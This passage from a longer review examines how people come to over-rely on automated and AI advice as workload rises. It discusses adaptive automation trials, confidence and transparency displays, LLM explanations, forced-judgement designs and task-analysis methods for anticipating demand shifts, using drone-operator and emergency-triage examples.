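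Even counting such crashes is difficult. According to KTVZ, the NTSB found that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash, which often leaves manufacturers unable to report crashes properly. Researchers would need crash data, and data on how drivers behaved in the same conditions when nothing went wrong, to find out whether drivers rely on the system more in some conditions than in others.

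## Trials of automation that adapts to workload

Uber's operator had the same job whether the road was busy or empty, and Patriot's standard mode was suited to a heavy missile attack whether or not one was under way. Adaptive automation instead takes on more work when the operator has too much to do, and gives it back when demand eases. This seems like a natural remedy for shifting demands, but by design it also increases reliance as demand rises.

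### Measuring workload and setting a trigger

Suppose the drone company adds software that can take over battery management when the operator is overloaded. The software needs a way to detect the overload. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes four basic kinds of trigger, which designers can also combine.

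| Trigger | Drone example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the task | A fifth drone takes off | Ignores how well this operator is coping |
| A model of workload | Software adds up the expected load from routes, alerts and radio calls | Treats all operators alike |
| The operator's performance | She misses two battery warnings | Reacts only after she has made errors |
| Physiology | Her heart rate or pupil size changes | Signals are noisy and differ between people |

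*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* points out that an event trigger can miss an overload when the task stays the same but fatigue reduces how much work the operator can handle. Physiological measures could in principle detect this, but *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017) warns that they vary in sensitivity and that people respond very differently to the same task.

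The amount of work transferred between the person and the automation also matters. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared performance and heart-rate triggers, each with a complete or partial transfer of the task. People made about 114% more errors with a heart-rate trigger and partial transfer than with the other combinations, which did not differ significantly. Designers therefore have to choose the trigger and the amount of transfer together.

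### Why the system needs two thresholds

Suppose the software scores the operator's workload from 0 to 100 and uses a single threshold of 70 to decide who manages the batteries. When her score reaches 71, the software takes over, which lowers her score by 15, to 56. That is below the threshold, so the software hands the batteries back. Her score returns to 71, and the cycle could repeat every few seconds.

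Separate thresholds prevent this. If the software takes over above 70 but hands back only below 50, it keeps the batteries when her score drops to 56. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the relief:

takeover threshold − handback threshold > drop in workload from the handover

However, a wide gap can keep the automation working long after she could cope without it, much as the operators in Gao and Lee's model stay in their current mode out of inertia. With a handback threshold of 50, she gets the batteries back only when her workload would be below 65 if she did all the work herself (50 + 15). With a threshold of 30, that workload would have to fall below 45.

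A lower takeover threshold makes the system adapt more often, and *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), a study of air traffic control, warns that designers may set the threshold arbitrarily if they do not understand its effects. Even under a sensible rule, the level of automation may take a while to settle. Lagu found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes.

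### Who authorises the handover

The software can hand a task over between operator and computer by itself, or it can suggest the change and wait for the operator to agree. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) compared several arrangements. Seventeen students kept two simulated reservoirs at safe levels while resetting gauges and clicking on bars that turned red. A computer could take over the gauges, and Montgomery counted how often students tried to reset them while it had control, a sign that they had lost track of whether the task was theirs.

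| Who switched the gauges to automation and back | Display updates with automation on | Mistaken responses per 100 of those updates |
|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 19 | 1.4 |
| Computer on, student off | 53 | 6.1 |
| Computer, both ways | 30 | 9.4 |

Students made the fewest of these mistakes when they turned the automation on and off themselves. They kept it on longest when the computer turned it on and left them to turn it off.

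In a second experiment, students made fewer mistakes when the computer told them when to switch in either direction but let them make the switch themselves. Mistakes also seemed to fall when the computer waited for performance to keep changing after crossing the threshold, instead of acting immediately.

But giving consent takes effort. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let some participants press a button to automate a tracking task for 10 seconds. Others got automation at the same times without choosing it. The people with the button did worse on a separate task and reported more workload. As with Kirlik's autopilot, the operator may have little time to request help when she needs it most.

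### The US Army trial

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested both consent and the amount of information on the display. Twenty-four US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and managed fuel, all at once on a computer.

The researchers considered real-time physiological triggers too unreliable for now, so they used a workload model that covered all 192 possible combinations of task states. The software used the model to estimate workload over the past 10 seconds and the next 5. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce workload most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the software picked a task to return to manual control. The automation's target score was 85% on tracking and 80% on the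 other tasks, which is about as good as a novice or slightly better.

Each aviator completed four 10-minute sessions. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software made the handover and the aviator could not reverse it. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let aviators adjust some of the software's decisions.

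| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
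| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking at the fuel task under automation | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload, while voluntary handover improved awareness and trust. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handover by default, with forced handover only in emergencies and explanations given mainly in training or on request.

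The workload conclusion is doubtful. In a combined analysis of ten measures, the type of display made a significant difference (p = 0.002) and the type of handover did not. But only two measures, multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights, differed significantly between the displays when analysed separately, and the published averages for both are better with the transparent display. The researchers reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may have misread the direction of the result. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed.

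Voluntary handover has better support. The researchers measured awareness by freezing the simulation and asking the pilots questions. Scores for understanding averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover. Part of this gain may come from memory, since one question was about which tasks had been automated, and people probably remember changes they made themselves. With voluntary handover, pilots were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the tasks (0.56, against 0.64 with forced handover).

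The display had mixed effects on awareness. Understanding was somewhat better with the opaque display, but scores for predicting what would come next were more than twice as high with the transparent one (0.63 against 0.29). This contradicts Vogl and colleagues' claim that opaque displays improve prediction, so the case for hiding the panel is weak here too.

The trust result matters most for over-reliance. The combined trust measures differed significantly between voluntary and forced handover (p = 0.002), but neither questionnaire score did. The only individual measure that differed significantly was how much aviators looked at the fuel task while the software managed it, which averaged 13% with voluntary handover and 26% with forced handover. Vogl and colleagues count less looking as more trust, but it could equally be less checking of automation designed to score only 80%. They do not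 report how many of the automation's errors the aviators noticed, so the trial cannot show whether they were saving effort sensibly or over-relying.

The modelled workload varied much less between aviators when the software forced handover (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6) than when the aviators decided (about 8), presumably because some ignored suggestions to hand work over. But all four versions adapted to workload, so the trial does not show whether any of them was better than fixed automation or no automation.

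### Backup or forced control in a car

A system that detects distraction can take over the work or hand work back to make the person pay attention. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove at a fixed 70 km/h on an empty road, and six times per drive a beep signalled them to change a CD.

In the backup condition, people steered, but the car took over if they looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. It gave control back after they had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds. In the forced condition, the car steered until the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds, then made the driver steer. This seemingly perverse design is meant to keep drivers watching the road. Cabrall and colleagues found that many 2017 cars with partial automation likewise returned control to inattentive drivers.

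| Result (medians, except for the first and last rows) | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the car steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Same, while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

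Forced control gave the best average position because the car did most of the steering, but drivers made large errors when they suddenly had to take over with a CD in one hand. The lane was 5 metres wide, so an error of 3.14 metres put the middle of the car outside it. By the study's strict standard, this was not significantly worse than manual driving. The simulator may have exaggerated the problem, because the steering wheel did not turn while the car steered itself, and the car's steering could jump when control returned to the driver.

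Drivers under forced control also seemed to look away from the road slightly more than in manual driving, the reverse of what the designers of such systems intend. With backup, they looked away even more. This did no harm in the simulator, where the automation never failed and drivers had been told to look at the CDs while changing them. The study does not show whether drivers with a backup would have noticed a steering fault.

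### Could adaptation build in over-reliance?

An adaptive system takes on the most work when the operator has the least time to check it. The drone operator slipped into accepting routes without opening them when her workload tripled, and an adaptive system could make the same change automatically whenever workload rises. She might also take on more work or pay less attention because she expects the system to step in, and the system would then be causing some of the overload that triggers it.

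Cabrall's results support the second part of this objection, since drivers gave the CD task more attention when they had a backup. Montgomery's results support the first part, because the adaptive system made reliance rise with demand. The computer's triggers turned automation on more as the task got harder, but students who controlled the switching themselves used it no more on hard versions than on easy ones. The scoring may explain the students' reluctance, though, because they earned points only for gauges they reset by hand.

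A handover can give the operator more time for checking, depending on which task the system takes. In the earlier example, the operator checks routes as long as a minute of her time is worth less than 3 points. Suppose it is worth 4 on a busy day. If the software takes over the batteries and this lowers the value to 2, she has reason to check routes again. But if the battery software is unreliable, checking it will use up much of the time it saved. If the software instead files the planner's routes automatically, she can no longer check them before the drones fly.

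The best support for the reply comes from Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser's experiment. Sixteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle on five-minute missions while answering radio messages and watching a map for units that moved. In one condition, an aid always took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

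| Second half of the mission | No aid | Aid always on | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Rated workload (1 to 100, whole mission) | 43 | 33 | 24 |

People with an aid clearly used the freed attention to notice more elsewhere. The difference between the two aided conditions is much harder to attribute to adaptation. The adaptive aid came on in all but 4 of 64 missions, at the same point as the fixed one, so people got almost the same help in both conditions. Even if the share of changes noticed in those four missions had risen from 0% to 100%, the average would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, and the gap was 15. Noticing map changes also differs from catching the aid's own mistakes, which the experiment did not measure.

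Bailey and colleagues had forty students watch for failures in one automated system while a separate tracking task switched between manual and automatic. For half the students, their own brain activity controlled the switching. The other half received the same pattern of switches regardless of their brain activity. The groups did not differ significantly in detecting failures, so matching help to the person's state made no clear difference. But both groups had equal amounts of automation, so the experiment does not show whether having less to do helps people check for failures.

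The evidence is better for giving work back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. Participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, and they caught significantly more failures afterwards. Detection improved both when everyone in a group got the task back on schedule and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did. A designer could therefore use a timer to return the task, provided that the operator can take on the extra work for 10 minutes.

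*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies but does not settle the dispute. It found that adaptive automation lowered workload by about half a standard deviation, improved performance by 0.35 standard deviations, and improved safety-related measures, such as detecting critical events, by 0.30. Johnson compared adaptive automation with both fixed automation and manual work, so some of the gain may come from having any automation at all. Johnson also warns that people may fail to step in because they expect an adaptive system to cope.

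### Lowering the demand itself

A manager can also reduce the operator's work instead of automating it, which leaves her no extra system to supervise. In the worked example, anything that brings the value of a minute back below 3 points gives her a reason to check. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which people monitored automation well when they had no other task, and Daly's distrustful participants rejected more advice when they had fewer aircraft.

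In the reconnaissance experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues made the radio task easier by addressing 16 of its 20 messages to the participant instead of 4, which left less doubt about whether to respond. Participants noticed 36% of map changes with the easier task and 27% with the harder one, averaged over all conditions. Their workload ratings did not change significantly, so asking operators whether they felt less busy would not have revealed the benefit. In a preliminary experiment without any aid, people identifying targets also noticed more changes when there were fewer targets.

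Software can be designed to shed tasks only when necessary. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) give the example of a pilot landing after an engine fire, when an adaptive system might withhold all but the most essential alerts. The pilot still flies the plane, but she now relies on the software to judge which alerts are essential, and she cannot easily check the ones it withholds.

The evidence on slowing the pace is mixed. In Montgomery's first experiment, removing a time limit did not significantly improve students' control of the reservoirs or the share of gauge problems they caught. The limit was set at one standard deviation above each student's average response time, so it probably affected few responses. Swaroop and colleagues used a more demanding timer, and people who saw advice first followed bad advice less often without the timer.

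None of these trials added staff, and the Uber investigation did not compare drivers with and without a colleague. Adding a second person also does not guarantee an independent check, because automation bias affects teams too.

Staffing and workload limits are also too slow for some demand shifts. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot wait for another operator, and in such a surge an automatic handover may be the only help that arrives in time. The drone company had much longer to respond when the operator's colleague fell ill, and could have hired a replacement for the week or left some of the six drones on the ground.

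## Trials of displays, explanations and required checks

If the drone company can't hire another operator or fly fewer drones, it can still change how the operator checks the planner. It can make checks quicker, direct them to the riskiest routes or make them compulsory. Most of these remedies take some of her time. She has to read a display before it can help her, and a compulsory check adds to the workload that made her stop checking.

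### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows a system's estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be correct. If these estimates are accurate, an operator with little time can check the low-confidence recommendations and accept the rest.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the effect of showing confidence labels with automated advice. On each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program called the Recommender advised them and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate, and four-fifths of the wrong recommendations were labelled "somewhat" confident.

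The students used the labels. They took longer over the less confident recommendations (12.0 seconds versus 10.3) and rejected more of the wrong ones (74% versus 64%), but they also rejected more of the right ones (13% versus 9%). Overall, they were no faster than students without labels and no better at telling good advice from bad.

This was a weak test of how labels could help a busy operator, because the students had only one task and little reason to save their checks for the doubtful missions. The earlier worked example suggests a larger benefit. If the planner marked half of its routes as doubtful and those routes contained four-fifths of the errors, the drone operator would keep checking them until a minute of her time was worth 4.8 points, instead of 3, but she would miss every error on the unmarked routes.

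A hurried operator could also reject all low-confidence advice without checking it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on in-flight icing, in which a confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias. However, many pilots always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even when it was right. This would have been a poor rule for the students, because 60% of the less confident advice was correct.

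Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, expected a confidence display to increase trust, compliance and safety. In their experiment, 56 psychology students steered a ship to avoid a collision, using an aid that recommended the correct turn about 75% of the time. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. They followed its recommendations about as often as the other students did (75% with the display, 72% without), trusted it no more and steered no more safely.

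Compliance with the aid fell from 81% on the easiest problems to 64% on the hardest, although the researchers had also expected people to rely on it more when problems were harder. The aid was never wrong on the easiest problems but was wrong on 41% of the hardest, and Pharmer and colleagues infer that the students noticed its errors and trusted it less. As with the grocery-picking robot, the task became harder for the machine too, so the result does not show what happens when an operator simply has more to do.

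The display may have failed partly because its figures varied so little. They ranged from 65% on the hardest problems to 80% on the easiest, while the aid's real accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. A student who believed the figures would have had little reason to treat the hardest and easiest problems differently.

Neither experiment varied the time limit or added a second task, so it is unclear whether confidence displays still work when demand rises.

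### Showing the system's reasoning

Human factors researchers call a display "transparent" if it shows how a system reached its advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Isabella Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency helps with both more and less reliable systems. They gave 193 people 120 missions each in a similar vehicle task, with a 60-second limit. The Recommender was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others.

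All participants saw a chart of the Recommender's scores for each vehicle's speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Half also saw which hazards the scores included, such as a thunderstorm, and how much each hazard had changed the score. If the scores left out a storm, its symbol was missing from the chart, so they could spot the mistake without redoing the calculation.

Having to read a display does not always add to an operator's work. With the fuller display, people reached correct decisions in an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0 without it (a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations), and rated their workload slightly lower (53 against 58 out of 100). Gegoff and colleagues think this was because their display used symbols and charts, whereas many earlier ones used text. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*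 also describes several transparent displays that shortened response times.

The fuller display also reduced disuse. With the basic display, people used correct advice from the 65% version less than correct advice from the 90% version, but this difference was no longer significant with the fuller display.

It did not help people catch wrong advice. Among people with the fuller display, those using the 90% version rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, while those using the 65% version rejected 76% (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked at the reasoning less closely when the system was usually right. They did not track eye movements, so people may instead have looked at the reasoning but misunderstood it. Each person using the 90% version saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so the 65% rejection rate is a rough estimate.

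If the fuller display cut the drone operator's checking time by a quarter, she would keep checking until a minute was worth 4 points instead of 3. But people may also decide faster because they check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with a more transparent display decided faster and verified the advice less often. The researchers count this as a benefit, but decisions did not become more accurate, which suggests that the display had not replaced the old check with a better one.

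#### Transparency under time pressure

Transparency has been tested more directly under higher demand than the other remedies. In the experiment with 25- and 12-second limits described earlier, Tatasciore and Loft also varied the display (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*). A fuller display improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm caused by the shorter limit.

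The display still helped people in a hurry, but they did not do as well as they would have with more time. It mainly helped them accept correct advice, which does little to reduce over-reliance.

The same seems to apply when people have a second task. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report that in earlier work, transparency did not offset the harm from other tasks done at the same time. They also pooled six of their group's experiments on the vehicle task and found that with fuller displays, people decided faster, perceived a lower workload, trusted the system more and accepted more of its correct advice. However, people did not reject significantly more of its wrong advice.

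In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose whether to see the fuller display. Opening it took one click and the information appeared at once, but students opened it on only 39% and 43% of missions. In the first experiment, they opened it more often on missions that looked difficult, but not on those where a mistake would cost them more money. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate. An operator with six drones would presumably open an optional display even less often, although these experiments did not vary workload.

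### Explanations in words

A system can also state its reasons in a sentence. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a version of the ship task described earlier, using data from 126 people. One of six other ships was hunting or shadowing the participant's ship, and all six moved whenever the participant did. An aid highlighted the most suspicious ship and updated its choice after every move, becoming more accurate as it gathered evidence.

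Half of the participants also saw a reason, for example that a ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid slightly more (5.5 against 5.0 out of 7, or 0.37 standard deviations) but were no more accurate. They paused for about 0.6 seconds longer when the reason first appeared, so at least some of them read it.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the written reason added little to what participants could already see. People who picked the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, whether or not they were given the reason. The researchers also suggest that tracking seven moving ships may have left participants little capacity to use it. If so, written reasons would help least when an operator is busiest, but the researchers did not vary the number of ships or the time available.

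The researchers also took the aid away for the last two trials. Participants then did worse than they had before using it. Those who had seen reasons were right 50% of the time, and the others 39%, but with only two trials each this difference was not statistically significant. Using an aid during a busy period may therefore leave an operator less able to work without it afterwards, and it is unclear whether reasons would prevent this.

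The table shows how often people accepted wrong advice in these experiments. None of the differences was statistically significant.

| Experiment | Information added | Wrong advice accepted without it | Wrong advice accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Confidence labels | 27% | 28% |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Confidence percentages | 51% | 61% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 90% reliable version | Hazards included in the scores | 33% | 35% |
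| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Hazards included in the scores | 28% | 27% |
| Patton and colleagues | Written reasons | 68% | 74% |

Each experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but in four of the five comparisons people caught fewer errors with the added information. There is therefore little sign that adding information alone helps people catch more errors, even when they are not under much pressure.

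#### Explanations from current AI systems

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any recommendation, and these can make over-reliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI largely when its prediction was wrong, though their overall accuracy did not change. People who saw the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide. An operator in a rush would lose time and accept more errors.

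*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written reasoning with highlights in the text. Roughly 95 tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no clear effect. Over-reliance was already common when people saw only the AI's suggested label. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%.

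According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that sources could help people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations could increase reliance. But the physicians described earlier adopted more wrong answers when those answers had citations, so sources may help only people who open them.

### Making the check quicker

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants in total. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

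This fits the worked example, in which the operator stops checking sooner if each check takes longer. A paragraph explaining the planner's route may take as long to assess as the route itself. If the planner marked the closest power line and showed the distance to it, she could check in a few seconds for the error she fears most.

The saving has to come from the check itself, though. The missing storm symbol in Gegoff's display made some errors quick to find, but people using the display decided faster without catching more errors. They may have used it to save effort rather than to check more thoroughly. An operator who uses a quicker check to clear her backlog may also get more work done without being any safer.

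*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which some people saw only part of an AI's solution. They relied less on incorrect answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them least. Leaving gaps for people to fill in may keep them thinking, but it also makes the answer slower to check.

Quicker checks are a promising remedy for over-reliance when demand rises, because busy operators stop checking when checks take too long. However, the recent trials with AI systems compared kinds of explanation, not workloads. Tatasciore and Loft's experiment is the closest test, and its display did not cancel out the effect of a shorter time limit.

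### Requiring a judgement first

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as hiding the AI's recommendation until people have given their own answer. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective versions. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

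Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

In the alien medicine task described earlier, Swaroop and colleagues tested requiring people under time pressure to answer before they saw the advice. This still seemed to help, since people followed fewer bad recommendations than when they saw the advice first. But they also took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. If a new patient arrived every 45 seconds, people who saw the advice first could just keep up, but those who had to answer first would treat about 65 of the 80 patients who arrived in an hour.

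So the requirement may still work for each decision but fail for the job as a whole. Mastrianni and colleagues take the same experiment as a reason to show advice first when time is short, since people were faster that way and about as accurate. That is sensible if a delay does as much harm as an error, but less so for the drone operator if a bad route would send a drone into a power line and a late one would only keep it hovering.

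People in that experiment could also overrun the timer. With a strict deadline, an operator might meet the requirement by typing a careless first answer just to see the advice, without having judged anything herself.

A compromise is to require a first answer only from some people or in some cases. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from people's behaviour in the first half of a session who would over-rely in the second half, and an exploratory analysis suggested that slowing these people down could make them more accurate. But without time pressure, people relied too heavily on advice shown at the start if it appeared in only some cases. Under time pressure, showing it in only some cases had no significant extra effect, perhaps because people were already over-relying.

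#### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems that carry out longer tasks often show the user a plan, which gives designers another place to require a check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people on five writing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

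After reading the plan and draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second group had to consider how the result would change if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this check reduced over-reliance most effectively, without increasing mental load. But the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, which missed the most errors, and not against the control group. The "what if" questions may therefore have made people worse at finding errors, and the evidence that the assumption questions made them better is weak. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a designer who asked users which check to keep might choose the wrong one.

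Each session lasted about an hour, and the experiment did not compare heavier and lighter workloads. A user supervising several AI agents at once would have to answer such questions for every plan, and might soon start clicking through them.

Making people slow down also doesn't guarantee that they check the advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when more was at stake, but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk*, by contrast, people verified the advice more when the stakes were higher, and rejected more of the wrong advice. They could use a calculator to verify it. A required pause is probably more useful if the operator can check the advice during it.

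### Training with failures

Training has an advantage over these other remedies because the operator completes it before the rush begins. If she practises with a planner that sometimes fails, she can learn how often it is wrong and what its mistakes look like.

Experiencing failures does not seem to be enough by itself. In the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the students saw 50 wrong recommendations over 200 missions and learned after each mission whether the advice had been right. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. In the later experiments on optional displays, students accepted more correct advice with practice, but practice had no clear effect on how much wrong advice they rejected. These students were learning from ordinary feedback, whereas a trainer could choose the failures deliberately, explain them and have people practise finding them.

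Explaining the system beforehand may help. In the first of two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. Students accepted 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which went against the rule they had learned, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also accepted less of its wrong advice (68%, compared with 85%). But the researchers had also changed the aid, and the comparison is between separate studies, so the explanation may not have caused these differences.

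Training could affect checking under load by correcting the drone operator's opinion of the planner. In the earlier example, this would keep her checking until a minute was worth 5 points instead of 3. If training also teaches her to recognise bad routes faster, so that a check takes 40 seconds instead of a minute, she would keep checking until a minute was worth 7.5 points.

None of the trials described here compared training with and without deliberate failures, or tested trained people as their workload rose. Such a test would be useful because Patriot crews kept making mistakes in tests even after the Army had trained them to question the system.

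## Finding and testing demand shifts before deployment

Few trials of displays, required checks or training varied the workload, so designers cannot look up how operators will behave when rushed. They have to work out which demands their own system may meet, estimate when its users will stop checking it, and test that estimate before release. Most of the methods are decades old, but no one seems to have studied them combined into one procedure.

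Suppose a hospital is buying a triage aid for its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse takes measurements such as pulse and oxygen level and asks what is wrong. The aid then proposes an urgency from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait), which the nurse confirms or changes. Two nurses share the 12 patients who arrive in a typical hour, but in an epidemic 36 patients arrive each hour.

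### Listing what could change

A larger caseload is the obvious risk, but anything that leaves nurses less time per patient can have the same effect. The hospital's list might include:

- more patients, because of an epidemic or a bus crash
- fewer nurses, because of illness or because managers cut a post after the aid saved time
- new duties, such as screening everyone for infection
- different patients, such as people with a new disease that was missing from the aid's training data
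- a return to normal, when nurses have time to work without the aid again.

The first four can all occur at once in an epidemic. Past caseloads would not reveal a planned staff cut, so the designer also has to ask managers what they intend to do with the time the system saves. For example, before the fatal crash of one of its self-driving cars, Uber had removed one of the two people in each car and given the other an extra task.

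Each item needs a number, because a description like "busy periods" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "36 patients an hour, with one nurse ill and an extra minute of screening per patient."

### Finding what makes the nurse check

Hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s, breaks a goal into smaller goals and specifies when people pursue each one. The analyst stops dividing a task when the probability of failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences is acceptably low. In the triage case, "decide how urgent this patient is" splits into measuring, questioning, comparing the proposal with the findings, and confirming the proposal. The analysis would show that a nurse can confirm a proposal without first comparing it with the findings.

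The designer can then ask what makes the nurse check each function now, and whether that would survive the epidemic.

| What the aid does | Why the nurse checks it now | With 36 patients an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes an urgency | She has time, and doubts its judgement of chest pain | She still doubts it but has little time |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | She must take a blood sample before closing the alarm | She still checks alarms, but nothing prompts her when an alarm is missing |
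| Orders the waiting list | She can see the waiting patients from her desk | The room is too crowded to see everyone |
| Writes the patient's notes | A doctor reads them before treatment | The check survives only if doctors still have time |

Interdependence analysis, from *Coactive Design* by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), examines how people and machines can support each other. For each part of a task, the analyst rates whether one party could do it fully, do it less than perfectly, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The analyst also rates whether the other party's help would make the work more efficient, make it more reliable, be essential, or be impossible. These ratings lead to design requirements for what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how each must be able to direct the other.

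On a typical day, the aid can propose an urgency, though not reliably, and the nurse's help makes the result more reliable. In the epidemic, she has the same skill but little time to use it. A designer should therefore fill in the ratings once for each level of demand, and count help as available only if there is time for it. The epidemic ratings would show that the proposed urgency no longer has its main check.

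### Estimating when checking stops

Timeline analysis, a simple kind of workload model, divides the time a job requires by the time available. Suppose measuring and questioning a patient takes 3 minutes, checking the aid's proposal takes 2, and choosing an urgency level without the aid takes 4. Two nurses together have 120 minutes each hour.

| Way of working | Minutes per patient | Most patients per hour | Nurses' time needed for 12 patients | Nurses' time needed for 36 patients |
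|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 7 | 17 | 70% | 210% |
| With the aid, checking everything | 5 | 24 | 50% | 150% |
| With the aid, checking nothing | 3 | 40 | 30% | 90% |

The nurses can check every proposal for up to 24 patients an hour. With 36, they have 12 minutes left for checking, enough for only 6 patients. If infection screening then adds a minute per patient, they cannot keep up even if they check nothing. If one nurse is ill on an ordinary day, the other can check everything only by working without a break.

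These figures are upper limits. Planning to use only 85% of nurses' time, to allow for breaks and for patients arriving in bunches, lowers the limit from 24 to about 20. Nurses may also stop checking before they run out of time if another task seems more valuable, as in the earlier threshold calculation. More detailed models rate how much each activity demands of a person's eyes, ears, thinking and hands, and add up the demands of activities that overlap. They can account for a nurse who listens to a patient while fitting a blood pressure cuff but cannot read the screen at the same time.

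There is little evidence that any of these methods predicts reliance. Task analysis shows where someone could skip a check, but not how often they will. Johnson and colleagues used interdependence analysis to design their winning entry in a simulated disaster-robot competition. The win is encouraging, but it could reflect the team's skill rather than the method, and the competition did not test over-reliance. Researchers have mostly compared workload models with people's workload ratings and performance.

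Aviators in the US Army trial of adaptive automation probably responded differently to similar suggestions from its workload model, which is some reason for caution. Kirlik's model came closer to explaining reliance, but Kirlik built it after seeing what the pilots did. For now, these estimates are most useful for choosing which levels of demand to test.

### Testing the same people in both directions

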